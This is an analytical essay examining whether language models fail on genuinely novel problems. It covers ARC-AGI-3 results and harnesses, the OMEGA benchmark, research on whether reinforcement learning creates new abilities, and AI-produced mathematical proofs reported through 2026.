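The hardest case for the checking view is the contest to train a small language model quickly, which METR calls the nanoGPT speedrun. METR credits AI with only five contributions, which make up a fairly small share of the progress. Secrecy and lack of spending explain little of this, because the contest is public, testing an entry takes few resources, and people have tried hard to win it with AI. METR quotes the AI researcher Jerry Tworek, who remarked on how little had come of all the computing used on it.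 Stronger models may have changed this since August, when these results were current. Still, the case suggests that a fairly reliable checker that takes few resources to run is not enough by itself, and that how often models produce an idea worth checking also varies by field.

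## Do models fail on problems built to be new?

Premise 2 of the ceiling argument is that models fail persistently on work outside their training distribution. Because exam questions may have been in the training data, some researchers test this premise by building their own problems, so they know what is new about each one.

### Skill at acquiring skills

The best known of these researchers is François Chollet, who wrote the programming library Keras. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that being good at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by training a system on enough data. If two players reach the same strength at a board game, one after 50 games and the other after 50 million, the first learned far more from each game and would probably cope better if the rules changed.

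Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without the weights that he gives to different tasks, the formula is roughly

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [ GD / (P + E) ]

P is what the system already knew about the task, E is how much experience it got, and GD, the generalisation difficulty, is how much of the solution that experience does not provide. Chollet defines all three by the lengths of computer programs. GD is the share of the shortest program for the whole task that would still have to be written given the shortest program for the practice cases. Nobody can calculate such lengths in general, so the formula is mainly a guide to designing tests. A good test uses tasks nobody has practised and relies on very little prior knowledge.

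Chollet's own tests are called ARC-AGI. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. The puzzles require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea that objects persist. They are *unseen*, and probably also *shifted*, because they look so unlike ordinary text. But they are designed to have no *conceptual gap*, since a child already has the concepts they require.

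### A game without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that at each step a player receives a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. The player gets no explanation of the rules, the goal or which cells form an object.

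In a public game called ls20, players discover that some of the actions move a block through a maze. A symbol at the edge of the screen changes when the block touches a certain tile, and the block can leave only when that symbol matches the one at the exit. Each move uses up part of a coloured bar, which penalizes wandering. Later levels add complications, and players have to reuse what they learned earlier.

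The score depends on how few actions a player needs. For each level it is

score = min(1, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline, set by the second-best of the people who tried the game for the first time. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Chollet (2026) reports that people can solve 100% of the games. That means that every game is solvable, not that a typical person would score 100%. Someone who needed 15 actions on that level would get 44%.

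Because of the squaring, an AI that finished every level slowly could in principle score below 1%, but the early models did much worse than finish slowly. In one game, cd82, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first of six levels by late July, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which traced their scores of under 1% to three recurring errors.

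### From below 1% to 100%

The scores then rose quickly. The first two rows below come from Zeng and colleagues, the third from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December results from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's own harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
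|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and stores what the model will need later. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it chooses to make. The other kind also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and condenses it when it gets too long. Even an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much better with its reasoning preserved, solving all six levels of cd82.

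The best score on ARC Prize's own harness rose from 7.78% to 62.7% in about two months. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the near-perfect result to a second harness, but that harness accounts for only the last 37 points. Those points are poor evidence that the model lacked anything conceptual. The second harness returns to the model only what the model had already worked out, much as people who play the games remember their own reasoning, so it could hardly have supplied an idea that the games require and Astra lacked.

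Other results from ARC Prize suggest the same. On the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, while the cost fell from about $48,000 to $26,000 because it finished games in fewer actions. With its reasoning preserved, it scored between 98% and 100% at every setting from medium to maximum. More reasoning effort seems to have partly made up for the loss of earlier reasoning. Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it was not winning through exhaustive trial and error.

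Some harnesses do supply a method. The one built by Zeng and colleagues requires a model to decide which cells count as objects, write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without this harness and 95.35% with it. The comparison somewhat favors the harness, because games that scored below 80 got a second run at a higher reasoning setting, and the better result counted. Still, the model had to find the rules of each game itself using the harness's method.

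By September, Astra was doing something similar without such instructions. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules and made up a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. This is at least a small version of the world model that LeCun thinks language models lack, though a grid with 16 colours is far easier to model than the physical world.

### Whether the games stayed new

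ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden so that models cannot memorise them. But developers can train a model on thousands of similar games, and a hidden game may then closely resemble the training data. Outsiders can't tell how much of this training developers have done.

An entry in the foundation's 2026 competition shows how much a system can learn while it plays. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built on an openly available model that ran for nine hours on a single graphics card with no internet access. They tried short series of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, even though nobody trained the model's parameters on the test games. That is nearly ten times the best commercial model's score in July, though on a different set of games.

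Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports similar evidence from an ordinary board game: Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This measures how much a system gains from practice, so it comes closer to Chollet's definition than a single score does.

Either explanation of the ARC-AGI-3 scores counts against premise 2. If developers trained on similar games, the early failure was of the shifted kind, and more of the right data fixed it. If they did not, models learned to handle unfamiliar rules in general. In both cases the failure lasted about half a year, which is too short to count as "persistently."

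Faisal reports that the foundation has concluded from the year's results in mathematics that frontier AI can now exhaustively work through open problems once someone has formalised them. It thinks the proofs drew on the same abilities as the games (acquiring goals, planning, memory and exploration), and that the remaining weakness is in coming up with new ideas. The foundation is designing ARC-AGI-4 around this "invention gap", which earlier versions did not test, and hopes to release it in early 2027. Chollet always meant his tests to find whatever people could still do and AI could not, so the new focus fits their purpose, though critics may call it moving the goalposts.

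### Three kinds of new mathematics problem

The OMEGA benchmark separates kinds of novelty that ARC-AGI mixes together. Sun and colleagues (2025) wrote programs that generate mathematics problems, which let them control exactly how the test problems differed from the practice problems. They borrowed three categories from the philosopher Margaret Boden's work on creativity.

*Exploratory* problems require applying a familiar method to a larger case. For example, a model that has practised counting rectangles in an eight-sided figure might have to count them in a twelve-sided one.

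*Compositional* problems combine skills the model practised separately. For instance, a model might learn to solve equations and to find greatest common divisors, then be asked for the greatest common divisor of the solutions of x² − 30x + 216 = 0. The solutions are 12 and 18, so the answer is 6.

*Transformative* problems require a different method from the one the model has practised. Suppose a model has learned to solve equations by trying small whole numbers, and is then given x⁴ − 10x² + 1 = 0. No whole number works, but substituting y for x² gives y² − 10y + 1 = 0, which the quadratic formula solves.

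Sun and colleagues first tested leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, on problems of increasing size. Accuracy fell steeply, to nearly zero on some kinds of problem. This could reflect a failure of exploratory generalisation, but a model that has learned the method could show the same drop because larger problems take more steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 10-step solution correctly 90% of the time and a 200-step solution only 13% of the time.

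They then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on the practice problems. The models improved a lot on exploratory problems, only a little on compositional ones, and hardly at all on transformative ones.

The last result supports premise 2 less strongly than it seems to, because the "transformative" method is new only compared with the methods in the model's most recent training. Replacing x² by y is a standard textbook trick, and it certainly appears in the earlier training data of a model trained on the web. The experiment therefore shows that a model rewarded many times for one method tends to keep using it, which is a real weakness but has little to do with missing concepts.

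People have the same weakness. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people a series of three-jar water-measuring puzzles that they could all solve by the same roundabout method. He then asked them to measure 25 units with jars that held 28, 76 and 3. The roundabout method fails here, but filling the first jar and pouring off 3 units works. Many people who had practised the method could not find this solution, while most people without the practice found it.

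The models tested in OMEGA are old by this field's standards, and the Qwen models were small even in 2025. Rerunning the tests on models from late 2026 would be more useful than arguing further about the 2025 results. Exploratory failures are the most likely to have decreased, because models now run programs for long calculations and check their own steps. It is harder to guess whether transformative failures have decreased too.

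### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning (RL) can give models new abilities or only make them more reliable at what they could already do. If it only makes them more reliable, the progress described above may be limited to what models learned from their original training text.

They usually argue about a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

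pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds, is 87%. A high pass@k at large k means that the model can solve the problem, even if it rarely does.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k. If a model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, its average pass@1 is 11% and its average pass@256 is over 99%. Suppose RL raises the first rate to 80% but makes the model rely so heavily on one approach that the second rate drops to zero. Average pass@1 rises to 40%, while average pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model is far more useful in ordinary work, but it can no longer solve the second problem.

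In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models did better when both had many. When one original model and its trained version each had 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics contest, the original solved every problem the trained version solved and four more.

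Lucky guessing is a serious concern here because the contest's answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the original models' reasoning on some of the hardest problems, and in most cases found at least one sound solution. They concluded that RL, as practised at the time, mostly brought out abilities the models already had. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did give it new abilities.

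One reply was that the training had been too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model reliably solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed however many attempts it got. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On mathematics that the starting model could already do, pass@k at large k sometimes fell, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

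Two of the ProRL researchers also worked on a more sceptical paper, *The Invisible Leash* (Wu and colleagues, 2025). It counted the problems that models became able to solve after RL and the ones they could no longer solve. When models had many attempts at each problem, the losses generally outnumbered the gains. So the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. RL can add abilities, but it often removes some too, and the result depends on the task and the training.

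*RL Grokking Recipe*, a 2025 paper by Sun and colleagues, shows how a model can gain an ability it lacked. The researchers used programming problems that a model had never solved in a large number of attempts. Because the model would have learned nothing from all-or-nothing rewards, they first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed near zero for a long time, then climbed abruptly to almost 100%. The new skill carried over to harder versions of the problems and to recombined ones, but much less well to transformative ones.

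*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, by Yuan and colleagues, tests recombination alone. They taught a model simple operations on strings of letters under meaningless names. If one operation reverses a string and another doubles each letter, applying both to "cat" gives "ttaacc". After RL on pairs of operations, the model could also handle longer chains that it had never practised. Training it to imitate correct answers did not have this effect. This result is more hopeful for recombination than OMEGA's, perhaps because the model had already learned the separate operations thoroughly.

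Results from 2026 have not isolated the effect of RL at the frontier. Frieder used RL-trained parameters in one of the selected entries for each competition, but attributes the high scores to a combination of many choices. The comparisons that do isolate the effect use small models with modest training. The leading companies do not publish pass@k curves for their largest models before and after RL.

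The dispute is also partly about words. With enough attempts, any model would eventually write any proof, as would the random program that Ruthenis described. Calling an ability "already present" is therefore informative only if the model shows it within a number of attempts that someone could realistically run. With a checker as good as Lean, that number may be large, and it matters little whether RL created an ability or made a rare one common. When people have to check the answers, raising a success rate from one in a million to one in ten is, in practice, a new ability.

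### How far puzzles resemble research

In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3 after proving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Anyone who judged the model's research ability by its puzzle score would have badly underestimated it.

High scores on these tests can mislead too. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2. The winning score in the previous year's competition, on the private puzzles, was 24.03%. A model that small could not follow a research paper, let alone write one, so narrow training can produce a fair amount of skill at these puzzles.

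ARC-AGI-3 is more like research than most tests, because players have to decide what to try and work out what the goal is. But a designer has made sure that each game has a solution, that it can be described with ordinary concepts, and that players quickly learn whether they have finished a level. Researchers can spend years on a question without any of these assurances. The games also take at most several hundred moves, so they provide little evidence of whether a model can sustain a line of enquiry for months.

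As a claim about unseen problems, premise 2 is less well supported now than when ARC-AGI-3 came out. Models still often fail on shifted problems when they first meet them, but better memory, more practice or a few months of development have overcome the best-documented failures. The most persistent failure in these experiments is sticking to a practised method when it no longer works, and the evidence for it comes from small models. None of the tests contains a conceptual gap, since the people who wrote the problems already had every concept needed to solve them.

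## Open mathematical problems solved by AI in 2026

In January 2026 Kevin Weil, who then led OpenAI's science team, told MIT Technology Review that he did not expect language models to make a game-changing discovery soon. "I don't think models are there yet," he said. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Science Chief Says LLMs Aren't Ready For Novel Discoveries* (2026) took this to mean that models could not discover anything new. A reader then posted the surrounding sentences, which showed that Weil meant discoveries on Einstein's scale and thought science could speed up without them. The statistician Nikita Zhivotovskiy told the same magazine that models seemed mainly to combine existing results, sometimes incorrectly, and did not produce new approaches. By June Weil had left OpenAI and was explaining why models had begun to solve problems beyond existing human knowledge, according to a16z's *AI Is Crossing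 the Frontier of Human Knowledge* (2026).

Unsolved problems test the ceiling argument better than puzzles do, because a model has no published answer to recall and nobody knows beforehand whether existing concepts are enough for a solution. But some problems considered open have forgotten solutions. In October 2025, OpenAI executives announced that GPT-5 had solved several unsolved problems, then deleted their posts because the model had found the solutions in old papers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI manager Weil*. That Christmas, two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced that a model had solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős. Within hours, another user found Erdős's own solution from 1977.

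If a thorough literature search finds no solution to a problem, the problem is very likely *unseen*. It is harder to tell whether its solution crosses a *conceptual gap*.

### Points one unit apart

The first historically significant proof from an AI model came on 20 May, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). It disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points spaced one unit apart in a row give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives 12.

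Erdős found that a finer grid does better. If neighbouring points are 1/5 of a unit apart, a point far from the edge has 12 partners at distance one, because 5² + 0² and 3² + 4² both equal 25. Other spacings give more partners, if they come from numbers that are sums of two squares in many ways:

| Number N (the spacing is 1/√N) | Factors | Partners of each point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 65 | 5 × 13 | 16 |
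| 1,105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 |
| 32,045 | 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 | 64 |

Each new prime factor doubles the number of partners. But the grid must be wide enough to hold the steps, so the number of points must grow by about the same factor as N. Because the primes keep getting larger, each doubling needs a bigger increase in points than the last, so the number of partners grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n^0.001. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does fundamentally better, and most experts agreed.

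The doubling has an algebraic explanation. With i as the square root of −1, the number 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and each prime of this kind gives a choice between two factors. OpenAI's model replaced these numbers with a series of ever larger number systems, in which the same small primes split into more and more factors, so it didn't need to keep adding larger primes. Roughly, each enlargement multiplies the number of points by one constant and the number of partners by another. If the constants were 1,000 and 2, the number of partners would grow like n^0.1, since 1,000^0.1 is about 2. Erdős had thought that growth by a fixed power of n was impossible.

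The model took the new points from a lattice with many dimensions and projected them onto the plane. The construction needs infinitely many suitable number systems, which a 1964 theorem by Golod and Shafarevich provides. The gain is tiny in practice. Will Sawin soon improved the result in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), but even the improved exponent is only about 0.014. With that exponent, the number of partners doubles when the number of points grows by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹.

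The new step was to see that number systems of growing size could solve a problem about points in a plane. The tools were decades old. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, as saying the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said very similar ideas were already in the literature and the model had not credited them. She also thought the experts who checked the proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one.

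That last claim is hard to assess, because the experts knew by then that a counterexample existed and what it looked like. According to theaivaults' *The 80-Year-Old Math Problem an AI Just Broke, Explained*, József Solymosi, an expert on the problem, noted that several specialists had tried to build a counterexample. Jacob Tsimerman, who also checked the proof, thought the model's advantage was that it could persist "in more treacherous waters" without becoming overwhelmed. A person would hardly have spent weeks trying to refute a conjecture that seemed true, using a difficult construction that nothing suggested would work.

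The case also counts against Martin Casado's suggestion to Misra that a model returns to whatever view most of its training text supports. Most of the literature treated Erdős's conjecture as true, and the model disproved it. But a conjecture that people merely believe is much easier to give up than a theory like Newton's, which had two centuries of measurements behind it.

Other mathematicians quickly extended the idea. Alon, Bloom and colleagues simplified and generalized the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). Bloom and three other mathematicians then used related techniques in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026). The conjecture is that a large set of numbers must have either many different sums or many different products. For example, adding pairs from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 gives 9 different sums, but multiplying them gives 14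 different products. The four found sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly than the conjecture allows. The version for whole numbers is still open.

### Proofs in July and August

In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture says that if a network of points joined by edges has no single edge that is the only link between two parts, then it has a collection of closed loops that together use every edge exactly twice. For example, the outlines of a cube's six faces together use every edge of the cube twice, because each edge borders two faces.

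The proof is short, yet specialists missed it for about half a century, so the length of a proof is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. This also complicates the idea that a model can get far from its training data by taking many small steps, because this proof has few steps and the difficulty was in choosing them.

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results from an unreleased version of its next model, Astra. The company said there had been no progress on the main result of any of the ten problems for at least a decade. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000, which Willison (2026) read as the price of each solution.

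One of the ten extended the work of the computer scientist Henry Yuen. Suppose two cooperating players who share quantum particles can win a certain game at most 90% of the time. If they play ten copies separately, they win all ten about 35% of the time. They might do better by playing all the copies at once and coordinating their answers across them. Yuen proved in 2016 that their chance of winning every copy falls as the number of copies grows, at least as fast as an inverse power of that number. The new proof shows that it falls exponentially.

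Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof starts where the 2016 paper stopped. It gets past the limits of Yuen's strategy with techniques that specialists in two other fields probably already know between them. This describes recombination, and Yuen is well placed to recognise it. The techniques were known "in some collective fashion", but perhaps no one person knew them all, which would explain why nobody had combined them before.

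### Whose method solved Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. If u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force, then

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

for a fluid that cannot be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The second term makes this conceivable, because it lets fast flow feed on itself. A simpler equation shows the effect. If a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square, it equals 1/(1 − t) at time t, and becomes infinite when t reaches 1. In a fluid, viscosity works against such growth, and nobody knew which would win.

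In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that blow-up can happen under a smooth outside force. This solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to Live Science's *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the preceding two months, and the company says those prompts could not have influenced its model. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with much help from AI, that blow-up can happen without any outside force. Terence Tao described the proof in the post *Unforced Euler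 singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the dispute from the published record. The answer doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, but it does affect what the proof shows about AI. If the agents came up with the method, they made one of the most important choices in the research, but if they started from a description of it, or even a rumour that it looked promising, people had already narrowed the search. Even a hint can matter a lot. In AlphaEvolve's grid experiment, the system found far better sets as soon as it was told that they existed. The Navier–Stokes proof is therefore strong evidence that AI systems can carry out a very difficult proof, but weaker evidence that they can choose the approach.

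### The October release

OpenAI's release of 6 October is better evidence in one respect, because it included a count of failures. It reported 372 results, in 722 manuscripts, from about 4,000 problems. OpenAI says almost all of the results came from a single agent working from a single prompt, whereas the 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes used millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues put the cost of this very roughly at between $100 and $1,000.

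Of the 372 results, 63% (about 234) fully solve a problem, and another 27% solve special cases. The full solutions cover 6% of the problems tried. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the results as being on the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems, and judge at least three worthy of a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics.

Within days of the release, the model had written Lean proofs of the main results of 300 of the 722 manuscripts, about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). The others initially depended on human readers to find errors, and some contained mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of one sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on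 the same construction. Leech and colleagues found that 14 more had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level. These numbers are low for 722 manuscripts, but few people can have read most of them in four days.

The release also shows that models can do more than find counterexamples, which make up only 78 of its 372 results, or 21%. The unit distance result had left this in doubt because it was itself a counterexample. Several experts said in May that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been mathematically much richer, because proofs of that kind usually need new insights that apply elsewhere. A model can disprove a general statement by trying many candidates until it finds one exception, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Success with counterexamples alone would therefore be little evidence of what models can do in the rest of mathematics.

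### A strip without zeros

The result that impressed mathematicians most concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, it is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Its zeros are the inputs for which it equals 0. Apart from some well-understood ones, they all have real parts between 0 and 1, so they lie in a vertical strip. The Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in October, says that they all lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is 1/2.

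The zeros matter because they determine how far the number of primes below x can differ from the standard estimate. A zero with real part β contributes an error of roughly x^β. If β could be arbitrarily close to 1, the error could be almost as large as x. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region at the edge of the strip, and that region narrows further up.

OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetric about the centre line, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, which rules out a quarter of the strip. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. Ignoring slowly growing factors, the proof limits the error in the estimate of this count to about (10²⁴)^(7/8) = 10²¹, while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10¹². The model proved the same for a family of related functions that describe, for example, how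 many primes end in 7.

The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich, chair of the mathematics department at Rutgers University, as saying that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called it "a very strong intermediate result" and added that nobody had imagined it could be proved without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

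Yet one commentator they cite summed up the proof's originality as "nothing much". The manuscript does contain a new sieve, a way of estimating how many numbers remain after striking out the multiples of various primes. But it describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Joining two known methods can be very hard, because each may need the problem in a form the other cannot use. The new step seems to be the one that removed this obstacle. OpenAI says the result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took much more than three hours of computing.

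Calegari's surprise and the "nothing much" verdict are compatible, since a proof can go further than anyone expected while using mostly familiar ideas. If that happened here, work of Fields Medal quality does not always need a new concept, and a system that could only recombine familiar ideas could still do some of the best mathematics.

According to Leech and colleagues, the model's 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions does without a formula that experts had sought for decades. The formula had to be of a certain simple type and pick out the whole numbers from among the fractions. Mathematicians could then have reused a 1970 result, which showed that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers, but nobody could find such a formula. Dropping the experts' plan is a modest kind of originality, but it is the opposite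 of what OMEGA's small models did when they kept using a practised method after it had stopped working.

### Two more conjectures fall

On 24 November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts the conjecture as one of the two big open problems in optimization. It concerns polyhedra, which are shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. On a cube, you can get from any corner to any other by walking along at most three edges. The conjecture says that on every polyhedron, the shortest such walk between any two corners has a length of at most some fixed power of the number of faces. OpenAI's model constructed polyhedra on which the shortest walk is longer than that, and the proof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The result matters for the simplex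 method, a standard way of finding the best plan under constraints such as budgets, because the method moves from corner to corner along the edges of a polyhedron.

GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in papers dated 4 December. Topologists treat two spaces as the same if one can be stretched into the other without tearing. A stricter standard also forbids creases. The conjecture is that any four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary sphere by the first standard also matches it by the second. The model constructed exotic spheres, which match by the first standard but not the second. The main result has a proof in Lean.

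Both results were *unseen*, but people had supplied the questions and the concepts needed to state them. For example, John Milnor found exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956, so the concept was 70 years old. The constructions may contain new concepts, but Lean cannot check for that, and topologists have not had time to study the December papers.

### What mathematicians say about originality

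Mathematicians who praise these proofs as creative often mean that the proofs recombine existing ideas. Roman Sauer, responding to the October release in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), was stunned by the model's solutions to two problems that, Sauer wrote, "could not be farther apart", and called both solutions "deeply creative". Both used a favourite trick of Sauer's, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer had recently used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and the model's contribution was finding that it also worked on these two problems.

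In May the mathematician Daniel Litt guessed that the model had been lucky to find a problem where experts had overlooked a fairly simple approach. Such cases are supposed to be rare among major open problems, but Litt added that "we're about to find out they're actually not that rare", which was a good prediction. Xiaolei Wu, who works on group theory, looked through the group theory section of the October list and found almost all the major open problems in the field. Either a great many famous problems could be solved with existing tools, or models had become able to do more than find overlooked approaches. The published comments don't settle which, and some proofs in the release may contain ideas that nobody has noticed yet.

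This makes Zhivotovskiy's complaint look half right. As far as anyone has shown, models mainly combine existing results, but doing so has produced new approaches. The unit distance construction was a new approach to its problem, although each part of it was old. It also led people to further results, which is one thing mathematicians want from a new idea.

These results don't show that models can choose which questions mathematics should pursue. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to the collection, points out that mathematicians also have to work out which conjectures are good. In every case above, a person had posed the question, often decades earlier. Henry Wilton, who had long cared about more than a dozen of the problems on the October list, calls open problems a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, and a system that only solves them uses up that resource.

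People have also done much of the explaining. Wouter van Doorn, who studies Erdős problems in his spare time, says AI deserves most of the credit for his recent papers because the ideas were not his. But he digests and generalises the models' arguments, and he thinks his final proofs are simpler and easier to read. Wilton found that the write-ups in the October release varied wildly in quality.

### What the unsolved problems show

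Early successes came mostly from a few fields. Most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics or graph theory, which Quanta reports have been more accessible to language models than other areas. They also vary widely in difficulty, so a model that improves a little can usually solve a few more. In January, according to The Decoder, Tao estimated that AI could solve 1% or 2% of open problems with minimal human help. Three large attempts in 2026 came with totals:

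| Announced in 2026 | Problems tried | Problems newly solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, Google DeepMind | 700 Erdős conjectures | 4 | 0.6% |
| May, Google DeepMind | 353 Erdős problems | 9 | 2.5% |
| October, OpenAI | about 4,000, from many fields | about 234 in full | 6% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the problems, budgets and systems differed. The May attempt used only problems that someone had already written in formal logic. If OpenAI's problems were harder than the typical Erdős problem, as OpenAI's description suggests, models improved more than the table shows.

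Marcus's complaint that OpenAI gave no count of failures also applied to its ten results in August, as Willison noted. Wilton made the same complaint about the larger release in October and objected that OpenAI had not explained how it selected problems. The total of 4,000 partly answers the first objection but not the second. A company that picks its own problems can raise or lower its success rate considerably. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI reported a 45% success rate in an earlier announcement. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a fairer test, in which Bloom chose 68 significant problems in advance and every system gets a fixed budget.

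OpenAI's model got no result on about nine in ten of the 4,000 problems. People had failed to solve these problems too, so the failures don't reveal a weakness peculiar to AI. A single success rate also doesn't show why the model failed, so it can't confirm that the unsolved problems need new concepts, which a supporter of the ceiling argument might claim. A model with a 9.3% chance of solving each problem would score about the same as one that could solve 9.3% of them and never the rest, but only the first would solve more by trying again.

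Repeated attempts can tell these cases apart, and a few people have made them by accident. Yuen set GPT-5.5 to work on the quantum problem about a month before Astra solved it, but GPT-5.5 did not make much progress. Wu tried many times to get ChatGPT to settle a famous question about Thompson's group F before the October model answered it. The wording of a prompt can also matter. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they led it to believe that the problem was easier than it was. The first failure in each of these cases did not mean that the problem needed a concept that models would always lack.

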